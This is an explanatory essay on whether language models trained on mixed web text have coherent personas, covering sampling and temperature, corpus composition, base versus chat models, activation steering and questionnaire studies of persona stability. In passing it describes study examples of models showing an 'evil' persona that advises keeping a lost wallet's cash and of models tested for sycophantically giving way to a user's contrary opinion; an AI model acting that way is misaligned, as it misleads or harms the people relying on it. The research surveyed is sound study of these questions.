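# Can a language model trained on mixed text have a coherent persona, and how do prompts produce role-play?

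## How a language model produces text, and what training on mixed text means

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers fit its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, to trillions of words, most of them from the public web. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They write in the first person, keep a fairly steady tone and will play a pirate or a Victorian governess on request. Whether such a system has a persona, roughly a set of traits that a speaker keeps across situations, depends a good deal on how the model produces text and what kind of text it was trained on.

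### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. The context is the sequence of tokens so far, and the prompt is the part that somebody supplies. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) define a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | context). For every context, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A small program around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the text so far is passed from one step to the next.

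Suppose the context is "As a child I lived in" and only three tokens can follow: London with probability 0.6, Ohio with 0.3 and Lagos with 0.1. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens these probabilities before the program draws a token. The network's last step gives each token a raw score z, and the program converts the scores to probabilities by the rule pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 London rises to about 0.78 and Lagos falls to 0.02. At T = 2 London falls to 0.47 and Lagos rises to 0.19. A temperature of 0 means always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

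A run is one continuation sampled from a given prompt, and two runs differ because their random draws differ. At T = 1, four runs in ten give this speaker a childhood outside London. If a run draws an Ohio childhood, which was not decided before the draw, Ohio schools and winters become more probable in later tokens because the childhood is now in the context. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possibilities as a tree that branches at every token, with each run following a single path through it.

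Even greedy decoding can, in practice, produce different texts from the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a chat model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which can change which token ranks highest when the top candidates are close. With arithmetic that did not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same. Identical texts are still weak evidence of a stable persona, because greedy decoding keeps only the most likely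 token at each step.

### What the training text contains

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the weights take shape. At each position in each document, the training program computes a penalty, −log P(token), where P(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Ohio" and the model gave it a probability of 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2 using natural logarithms. With a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. The program makes small adjustments to the weights to lower the average penalty. The model achieves a low average by predicting text that fits each page's writer, whether an Ohioan or a Londoner, and no term in the penalty rewards keeping the same biography across pages.

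Few companies publish what their models train on, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.9%. Nearly all the rest is mathematical web pages and papers, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

"Web pages" include many kinds of text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a separate corpus of 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text by format. It used a small classifier that matched a much larger model's confident labels about 92% of the time, so the shares it reports for each format are approximate.

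| Format, after Wettig and colleagues | Share of tokens | Who speaks (an interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | One writer |
| Product pages | 11.5% | Nobody in particular |
| News articles | 9.0% | A journalist and the people quoted |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | Many people, often at odds |
| Content listings | 7.9% | Nobody |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | A neutral voice, often with several editors |
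| Audio transcripts (interviews, hearings, films) | 2.5% | Usually two or more people |
| Tables and other structured data | 2.1% | Nobody |
| Creative writing (stories, novel chapters, poems, lyrics) | 1.9% | A narrator and characters |

Hardly any of this text carries a label for its author. Ettinger and colleagues strip web pages down to bare text before training, which is common practice. A name may survive in a byline or a username, but the model is trained to predict it like any other text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that standard training treats a joke about Tim Cook of Apple and a biography of him as equivalent samples. They put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A model of 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard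 model trained on 50% more text. Tests with scrambled addresses indicated that the gain came mainly from grouping documents by source. They trained each model only once, so small differences in score are weak evidence, but the gain recurred across several model sizes and corpora. A web domain identifies a site rather than an author, and standard pretraining omits it.

A single document can also have several speakers. A comment thread can hold a question, a sneer and a patient correction, and an interview or a novel may change speaker every few lines. A model that kept its first voice throughout would predict such text badly and incur a high penalty in training, so it has to learn to change voice when the speaker changes.

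Much of the text has no personal speaker. Product pages, listings, tables, spam, legal notices and documentation make up about a quarter of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. Other collections, such as *MixtureVitae* (2025), a largely openly licensed dataset, include patents and company filings. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treats training text as the work of agents with beliefs and aims, but he concedes in a footnote that real corpora also contain automatically generated text and text with no particular communicative intention.

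Developers partly decide which voices are most common in the mixture, so it isn't a representative sample of human writing. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues scored web pages with a classifier whose examples of good text included logs of conversations with chatbots. They then dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Wettig and colleagues found that an earlier filter of the same type nearly triples the share of creative writing and cuts the share of product pages to about a fifth of what it was.

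### Base models and chat models

A model trained only to predict the next token of a corpus is a base model. Post-training turns it into a chat model, which answers as an assistant by default. This stage uses dialogue in a fixed layout, with marked turns for a user and an assistant, to make the assistant's turns more like what the developer prefers. Ettinger and colleagues used three methods on Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on complete sample answers. Direct preference optimisation takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model generate answers and reinforces those that pass a check, such as a correct sum or working code. All three methods change the weights, but the model still produces a next-token distribution, and the sampling loop is the same. Post-training takes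 less computing than base training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

In an invented example, a base model receives the bare text "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?" and continues it differently in three runs. In one, the tenant goes on to give the date of the move and the state of the carpets. In another, a second forum user replies that the same thing happened to him, and in the third, a list of links to other housing questions follows. All three are reasonable predictions of what comes next on a web page. Given the same text, a chat model advises the tenant to check the tenancy agreement, write to the landlord and consider a small claim. Its wording varies from run to run, but the speaker is an adviser each time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a real continuation from the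 base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The text concerns Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The base model continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference, and did not add an assistant's comments on the ethics of the situation.

The two kinds of model are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the first and longest stage of Olmo 3's training. To prepare for post-training, they then trained the base model on a further 100 billion tokens, about 6% of them synthetic instruction data and about 8% written-out reasoning. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another recent model, likewise lists synthetic question-and-answer pairs and instruction-like data in the pretraining corpus. Web crawls that run to the end of 2024, as Olmo 3's does,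 will also have picked up chatbot-written text. A model trained on human web text alone is therefore now something of an idealisation, and if a recent base model answers a bare question in a helpful tone, one cannot conclude that ordinary human writing produced that tone.

### Activations and steering

Besides the text, researchers can also look for a speaker in activations, the many intermediate numbers a model computes between reading the context and producing probabilities. Andreas describes an early experiment on activations by Radford and colleagues in 2017. They trained a small network, of an older design, to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. The value of one of the network's 4,096 internal units predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was positive or negative. When the researchers held that unit at its highest or lowest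 value, the network generated glowing or scathing reviews accordingly.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, one unit seldom corresponds so neatly to one trait, so researchers work with directions instead. Every token position has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from these lists and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a matrix converts the list into a score for each possible next token, and the scores become probabilities (*One Token Can Be Enough*, 2026). A list of d numbers fixes a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction is a way of moving through that space.

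The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to record activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *VIAS* (2026), which describes a method for steering towards several values at once, builds its directions this way. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a multiple of the direction v to the activations h during generation, so that h becomes h + αv. A larger α steers more strongly, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction.

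The effect of steering on the text is easiest to see at the last layer. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score of token t there is the dot product uₜ·h, where uₜ is that token's row in the final matrix. Steering changes the score to uₜ·h + α(uₜ·v), which raises the scores of tokens whose rows point along v relative to the others. Researchers often steer at earlier layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, leaving half the network to process the result, and uses greedy decoding so that any difference between outputs comes from α rather than random sampling. Once a steered token enters the context, it also influences everything after it, as a word in the prompt would.

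*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that researchers have used activation steering to control refusals, factual accuracy and personality, but that exactly why it works remains unclear. Changing activations can damage fluency or reasoning, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) notes, and the same change has different effects in different contexts. *VIAS* adds that the directions for two different values can nearly coincide. A vector labelled "honesty" may therefore affect more than honesty. Still, steering lets researchers test whether a pattern inside the network affects what a speaker says, which they cannot determine from transcripts alone.

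Pretraining rewards a network for continuing any author's text in that author's style, and for continuing text with no particular author. Users and developers ask the same network to take on a particular persona. Can a network trained to predict everyone's text do that, and what would count as success?

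## What a persona is, and three ways it can be coherent

Whether a language model can have a coherent persona depends on what "persona" means. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the term has no precise definition for language models and that recent papers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character".

Their working definition of a persona is a behavioural disposition of a language model, which they specify with a written description and a scoring rubric. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the disposition. The four personas they study are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. In their example of the evil persona, someone asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash, and the response recommends keeping the money and returning the wallet empty.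 A persona defined this way is easy to measure, but the definition doesn't describe a speaker, so two responses can both score 90 for evil and have nothing else in common.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the set of latent characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. They are latent because a reader can't observe them directly and has to infer them from the text. Inferring them makes the speaker easier to predict. For example, if a forum user's earlier posts show that she is a retired nurse with no patience for homeopathy, a reader can guess how she will reply to a question about sugar pills.

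Andreas works with agents. An author has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. Together they shape an intention I to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p_agent,  I ~ p_intention(· | B, D),  U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

A training corpus contains only utterances, but Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind them. On this account, a persona would be roughly a set of beliefs and desires. This leaves out manner of speaking, since two people who share both can still differ in how often they swear.

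Minder and colleagues' definition is the easiest to build on, because its list of persisting characteristics can include both beliefs and single dispositions. With knowledge added to that list, a persona is the set of traits, values, knowledge and style that stay with one speaker across situations and help predict what that speaker says. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) contrasts an older picture of characters as short-lived products of role-play with newer evidence for coherent, repeatable personas. A villain who speaks two lines in one story is not evidence of a repeatable persona.

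### Styles, traits, job titles and names

A prompt that asks for a persona often produces only part of one, and the writing style can stay the same when the persona changes. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that generates encyclopedia articles from models, compares articles on the same subjects under different political personas. The left-leaning persona gave more space to progressive figures, and the conservative one gave more to established institutional figures. The frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 between personas (1 would mean identical proportions). The paper treats this as a stable fingerprint of the model. But any two encyclopedia articles in English use "the" and "of" at similar rates, so the similarity may come as much from the genre as from the model.

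A single trait is also not enough to define a persona. If we know only that a speaker is humorous, we can expect jokes, but we can't predict whether the speaker is kind, religious or good at chemistry.

Job titles look more informative. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas such as nurse, pilot and economist to five models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and held short conversations, five times over. A judge model labelled the open-ended responses, and the researchers measured how scattered the labels were with normalised entropy:

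H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

Here P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and |X| is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the responses are spread evenly across the labels. With two labels, an 80–20 split gives 0.72. When the prompt assigned an occupation, entropy for occupation was between 0.21 and 0.42 depending on the model, but entropy for political stance was between 0.74 and 0.92. Some of the variation in political stance comes from the scoring, since Reusens and colleagues counted a neutral response as a random one, and a pilot's story about his weekend may never mention politics. Personality was more consistent under the same prompts, with entropy between 0.15 and 0.31. They attribute such consistency in traits the prompt didn't assign to stereotypes and to the models' defaults, so a nurse persona may be agreeable because of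 stereotypes about nurses or because the model is agreeable by default.

How much a name specifies a character depends on how much the training text says about its bearer. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) instructed models to be Gandalf and relied on their having seen enough Tolkien. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed a harmful character for a base model, they wrote a description of somebody called Alex. Any other name would have worked, because the character came entirely from the description.

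### Three kinds of coherence

A speaker that is consistent in one text can contradict itself in the next, so it helps to state what we are holding fixed when we look for contradictions.

| Kind of coherence | What stays fixed | What varies | An invented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | One continuation or conversation | The place in the text | An only child phones her sister |
| Across-run | The prompt | The random draws | A vegetarian in one run orders steak in another |
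| Across-context | The speaker | The prompt, task or topic | A pacifist in an essay favours invasion in a quiz |

A persona is not always coherent, even within a single run. Andreas quotes a passage from an early GPT-3 model in which the narrator says she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, but also that her mother always made it for her as a child. An author with settled beliefs about that childhood would not write both sentences.

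He also built a toy case that separates the first kind of coherence from the second. He trained a small network on 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. A-authors believed one set of propositions, B-authors believed a different set, and O-authors believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each type wrote about a third of the documents. Of the texts sampled from the trained network, 31% fitted an A-author, 33% fitted a B-author and 36% fitted only an O-author. A simple classifier predicted the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. Each text in the A and B groups was coherent, but the two groups contradicted each other, so these texts had within-run coherence without across-run coherence. The O-authors complicate this, because a text that faithfully continues a confused author will also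 contradict itself.

How much coherence to require of a persona depends on the purpose. Beckmann and Butlin summarise the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal about what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. His criteria include coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and persistence through a conversation. A speaker that exists for only one conversation could meet both. Someone who wants the same tutor on Monday and Tuesday also needs across-run coherence, and across-context coherence if the subject changes.

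Coherence across runs does not guarantee coherence across contexts either. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of personality traits in language models and agent systems, found that scores hardly varied when measured repeatedly under neutral conditions, but changed when the prompt supplied a location or a life event. In AutoGen, a framework for running several model agents together, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale in several locations. In CAMEL, another such framework, it mostly fell by 4 to 6 points. Such a shift is not necessarily a fault, because people are also less conscientious in some places than in others.

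### One persona in different situations

Minder and colleagues require a persona to have consistent values but not identical behaviour. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because her way of responding to each situation stays the same. Predicting her behaviour well requires knowing both her persona and the situation. In symbols, P(behaviour | persona, situation) should be stable, while P(behaviour | persona), averaged over all situations, can be arbitrarily spread out.

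A surgeon might be brusque in the operating theatre and gentle on the ward, and a stranger who knew this could predict her tone in either place. If her gentleness on the ward depended on whether somebody had mentioned chess a minute earlier, the prediction would fail, and we would start to doubt that "gentle on the ward" described her. Kovač and colleagues make the same distinction for models, arguing that expressed values should change when the instruction names a different character but not when the small talk changes.

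This definition can be abused, because a persona with enough exceptions ("honest, except in French") can fit any sequence of behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin describe an answer from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. The attributed beliefs and desires must be coherent and relatively simple, and the theorist must not divide the system too finely. In practice, we can infer the persona from some situations and test whether it predicts behaviour in others. A persona fails this test if it needs a new exception for each new prompt.

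Researchers more often make the opposite mistake and treat any variation as error. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites a review of 52 articles on building personas with generative AI, none of which measured how one person varies between contexts. Datasets in this tradition give each synthetic person a fixed profile. A model that portrayed the surgeon well would score worse when judged against such a profile.

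### A novelist, an encyclopedia and two home towns

Suppose a base model continues a novel in which a bishop argues with a smuggler. The two contradict each other about God and the law, but the run is still coherent if each man's lines fit his character. Within-run coherence is therefore a property of a speaker rather than of the whole run. If a judge model scored the whole page for piety, it would return a middling score that described neither man. Andreas's account handles this case better because it covers both the agent who produced the text and the other agents mentioned in it. The novelist may also have a persona, visible in what she finds funny and whom she pities, but a reader needs several of her books to distinguish it from the demands of one plot.

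Encyclopedia prose has one of the steadiest styles in any corpus, though often no single person wrote it. A rubric would score an article on limestone close to zero for evil and humour, but those scores reflect the genre rather than anyone's character. In Andreas's terms, the article expresses many beliefs but hardly any desire except to inform. Even so, the *LLMpedia* comparison found political leanings in the choice of whom an article mentions, so a neutral tone does not prove that a text has no persona behind it. A workable criterion for a persona is whether inferring a speaker helps predict the text. It would help very little with the limestone article, but it might help quite a lot with an article on a disputed election.

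In the third case, two runs of the prompt "As a child I lived in" produce one speaker from London and another from Ohio, because the place is chosen at random. Each speaker can be coherent within its run. Across runs, their biographies are not coherent, but the speakers may still agree on much else. If both are dry, sceptical and fond of trains, the prompt has fixed their temperament but not where they grew up. Across-run coherence therefore depends on which attributes repeat. Neither place is a mistake, because the prompt didn't name one, but the London run would be wrong if the prompt had specified Ohio.

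### Repeating, reordering and rewording a questionnaire

Most measurements of coherence use questionnaires from psychology. The most common is the Big Five Inventory, in which respondents rate 44 statements about themselves from 1 to 5 and receive scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. What a study measures depends on what its designers change between one use of the questionnaire and the next.

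Repeating the same questionnaire mainly measures across-run coherence. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested six base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, and the post-trained version of each, on the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire. Each item ran 27 times, with three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, so the results also reflect a little variation in context. The post-trained models' answers varied significantly less on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. The size of the drop is unclear, because the paper's text gives 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, while a figure caption gives 60 to 66%. The direction is plausible, since a base model is filling in a form for an unidentified person, and little in the prompt would keep its answers the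 same from run to run.

A detailed prompt can make a model's answers very repeatable. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had six models play patients from published cases and complete a clinical questionnaire in 50 independent runs. For five of the six, the standard deviation averaged only 2 to 4% of the mean score, and 30% of all combinations of item and condition produced the same answer every time. The scores were also higher than the published ones, so the models consistently played patients who were sicker than the real ones.

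The mildest test of across-context coherence is to reorder and reword a questionnaire while keeping the speaker and the subject the same. *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called PERSIST. It combines the Big Five Inventory with 27 statements on manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness, and presents them in 250 random orders and 100 rewordings. The main experiments used post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Only the tests of reasoning used DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Claude models. In all the other tests the temperature was 0, so the variation came from the order and wording, not random sampling.

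Larger models were steadier, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine orderings out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. The instability at that level is real, though the paper's suggestion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour seems a lot to rest on it. Some of the other results are harder to shrug off:

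- Writing out reasoning before answering made the answers more variable, apparently because different runs produced different justifications.
- Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context steadied the four models above 50 billion parameters and unsettled the 19 smaller ones.
- Replacing human-specific items such as "Is depressed, blue" with equivalents suited to a language model made no significant difference to the variability.

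Other tests give different results on how fragile the scores are. *CAPE* (2025) also varied the order of questions and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo kept stable profiles, much as people do, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly. A survey, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), lists studies that report near-human stability in some models and greater reliability in larger ones. These results suggest that only some models, often small ones, are sensitive to question order.

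### Changing the conversation

In 2024, Kovač and colleagues set a harder test of across-context coherence, and their method is still useful though the models they tested are now dated. They checked whether a persona's values stay the same when the topic of conversation changes, as a character like Gandalf's should. They tested 21 models, some base and some post-trained, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. Each model played one of 60 Tolkien characters or 50 real people. It exchanged a few messages about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke with a copy of itself playing the user, then answered a 40-item questionnaire that scores ten values, including tradition, benevolence and power.

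Rank-order stability compares characters with each other: does Gandalf come out as more benevolent than Boromir whatever the topic? The researchers rank all the characters on a value after each conversation and correlate the rankings. For n characters without ties, the standard rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a character's two ranks. If four characters keep their order except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.8. A full reversal gives −1. Ipsative stability makes the same kind of comparison inside one speaker: does Gandalf always put benevolence above tradition?

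A model that gave the same answers for Gandalf and Sauron after every conversation would have perfect ipsative stability, but there would be no stable differences between the characters to rank, so only rank-order stability shows whether the assigned characters remain distinct.

On that measure the best model, the post-trained Mixtral 8x7B, reached 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B, a base model, reached 0.46 for the real people. Kovač and colleagues compared these results with long-term studies of human values, where the correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. The human rankings changed less over several years than the models' rankings did after a conversation about chess. The models generated new conversations each time, so some of the instability may come from variation between runs rather than from the topic.

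Without an assigned character, ipsative stability was much higher, at 0.84 for the post-trained Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen-72B. Every post-trained model scored higher than its base version, with Llama 2 70B rising from 0.17 to 0.47. Post-training did not raise rank-order stability as reliably. Kovač and colleagues suspect that post-training makes the default speaker more stable but makes villains and other unwelcome characters harder to play.

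### What a speaker reports and what it does

All these scores come from a model's ratings of statements about itself, and in PERSIST each rating is a single digit. Critics doubt that such ratings measure what they measure in people. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticises Big Five testing of language models on psychometric grounds, and notes that this testing already informs claims about governance. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes the claim in its title. If a persona is supposed to predict what a speaker does, the ratings should at least predict behaviour on other tasks.

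Han and colleagues checked this in 12 post-trained models, from small Llama and Qwen models up to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This tests across-context coherence, since the context changes from a questionnaire to a task. A card game measured risk-taking by having the model choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, some of which carried penalties. A word-association test measured social bias. Factual questions measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy and whether that confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its answers. Finally, the model answered moral dilemmas and then saw them again with a user's contrary opinion, which tested whether it would give way.

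Only about 24% of the links between a reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, where chance would give 50%. Instructions to be agreeable raised self-reported agreeableness so much that the score strongly predicted whether the instruction was present (a standardised regression coefficient of 3.95), but they barely changed the tendency to give way to the user (0.03). In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a strongly marked persona kept describing themselves in the same terms throughout a conversation, while outside ratings of how they came across declined. Among Kovač and colleagues' simulated Tolkien characters, those who scored higher on benevolence gave more coins to beggars, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 even in the best model.

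Han and colleagues compare models to a human pattern, but a model could depart from that pattern and still be consistent. If a model reported strong self-control and always gambled, its questionnaire would still be informative to anyone who knew the rule. This could explain the links that ran in the wrong direction, but not the three-quarters of links that were not significant in either direction. Model size may matter more. The small and medium models performed at chance, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were somewhat above it with wide margins of error, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction in 82% of cases, clearly better than chance. Han and colleagues left out reasoning models, and their sample predates the systems of 2026, so the gap they measured may since have narrowed.

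## Why a model of many authors has no single persona by default

Neural chatbots were known to describe themselves inconsistently well before ChatGPT. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. The model gave its name as Julia and its date of birth as 20 July 1977, but said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?"

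Random sampling is an unlikely cause of the inconsistent persona, since Vinyals and Le describe using greedy decoding. The subtitle files did not mark who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply by a different character, and the network had no way to learn which lines belonged to one person. They also trained a similar network on chats from an IT helpdesk, where special tokens marked the turns and one party was always a support specialist. In the three sessions they print, that network responds as a technician throughout. Three chosen samples are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a model keeps a consistent role when all the answers in its training data come from people in that role.

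Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, found the same contradictions in a network trained on about 25 million Twitter exchanges. Its answers placed its home in Los Angeles, Madrid or England and gave its age as 16 or 18, depending on how the question was worded. They attribute this to choosing the most likely reply, which they describe as "in effect a consensus response" of everyone in the training data.

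The most common answers in a corpus can contradict each other even when no individual contradicts themselves. Suppose 40% of the people in a corpus are lawyers, 30% are doctors and 30% are nurses. The most common answer to "What is your job?" is "lawyer", given by 40%. The most common answer to "Do you work in a hospital?" is "yes", given by the 60% who are doctors or nurses. A network that gives the most common answer to each question therefore describes a lawyer who works in a hospital, although the corpus may contain no such person.

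### Adding a speaker variable

Li and colleagues addressed this by identifying the speaker to the network. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers, and fed it into the network at every step of that user's replies. Training adjusted the vectors along with the other weights to reduce the prediction error, without any labels for age or country, so users who wrote similar replies ended up with similar vectors. If one British-sounding user had said that she lived in the UK, the network could give the same answer for another who had never mentioned it.

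Adding the speaker vectors lowered perplexity on held-out Twitter conversations from 47.2 to 42.2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty per token, so the penalty fell by about 0.11. Li and colleagues also wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in, and asked crowdworkers which network's answers were more consistent. Excluding ties, the crowdworkers preferred the network with speaker vectors in 56.7% of cases. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary network.

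The comparison supports the diagnosis that speaker identity was missing, because the vector was the main difference between the two networks. If a message alone determined its reply, knowing the speaker could not have improved the predictions. The gains were modest, though, and perplexity may have fallen partly because the vector captured users' favourite words rather than facts about them. Contradictions also remained. One simulated user gave its major as business but said it studied psychology at college. A vector fitted to about 90 turns of a person's tweets probably cannot record a degree that the tweets never mention. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a later account of this line of work, states the diagnosis more generally, saying that when a system selects responses by likelihood, nothing guarantees that its answers to several questions will agree.

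### The speaker as a hidden variable

A base model has no slot for a speaker vector, so any information about the speaker has to come from the context. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the text such a model learns to predict as a mixture:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context and z is the speaker, including passing states such as emotions and goals. The training data contains no labels for z. The probability of an utterance is an average of the probabilities that each possible speaker would produce it, weighted by p(z | c), the probability of that speaker given the context. The integral becomes a sum if the number of speakers is finite.

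One could generate text from this formula by picking a speaker at random according to the weights and then sampling what that speaker would write. The program that samples from a language model draws only tokens and never picks a speaker. But if the model's probabilities match the mixture, both procedures produce any given text with the same probability, so a reader could not tell from the output which one was used.

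We can split any distribution over text this way, for any definition of z, so the formula alone implies very little. It becomes a substantive claim about a network only if the network's predictions change with the context in the way the weights over speakers should.

### From the training penalty to separate speakers

The average training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the mixture, and a bare context does little to narrow down z. So if the program samples directly from the model's distribution, separate runs from a bare context will have different speakers rather than a single default persona.

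For the premise about the penalty, let p be the distribution of continuations in the corpus and q the model's distribution. The average penalty is then

−Σ p(u) log q(u) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the corpus distribution, does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when the two are equal. Suppose speakers A, B and C wrote 50%, 30% and 20% of the documents, and each always opens with a different phrase. A model that gives the three phrases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 1.03. A model with a firm persona, which gives them 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, has a lower penalty on A's documents (0.04 instead of 0.69), but it does so much worse on B's and C's that its average penalty is 1.99. Training therefore pushes its probabilities back towards the mixture.

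Kang and colleagues claim an exact match only for an idealised model trained to convergence on unlimited representative data. No real model meets these conditions, and developers filter their corpora heavily. But an unrepresentative corpus changes the weights of the speakers without reducing them to one, so the mixture can have a most common voice without having a persona. For example, Li and colleagues noticed that British users were over-represented in their Twitter data, and their network without speaker vectors replied that it had eaten fish and chips for dinner.

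If two runs start from the same context, the probability that they have the same speaker is the sum of the squared weights, Σ p(z | c)². For A, B and C in a bare context, this is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so 62% of pairs have different speakers. If the context contains something typical of A and the weights move to 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the probability rises to about 0.92. By Bayes' theorem, that shift requires A to be about 19 times as likely as B, and about 38 times as likely as C, to produce the added text. With a thousand equally probable speakers instead of three, two runs from a bare context would have the same speaker only one time in a thousand.

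A short description narrows the range of people a model might write as less than people tend to expect. A prompt for a 40-year-old nurse from Ohio still fits thousands of nurses, so one run may produce a churchgoer and another an atheist. This variation, like a childhood in London in one run and in Ohio in the next, "is not a model error", as Kang and colleagues put it. To keep the churchgoer, an experimenter has to add her churchgoing to the context of every later request or start from a longer life story that fits fewer people.

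*On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 forum post, reaches the same conclusion about base models. According to the post, they predict or simulate every process that generated the training data and have "no reason whatsoever to identify with any of those generating processes". The post does not extend this conclusion to chat models, which it describes as developing consistent personas during post-training and perhaps acquiring a persistent character distinct from the assistant. Kang and colleagues agree that the argument changes after post-training, which they hold makes the personality part of z largely independent of the context.

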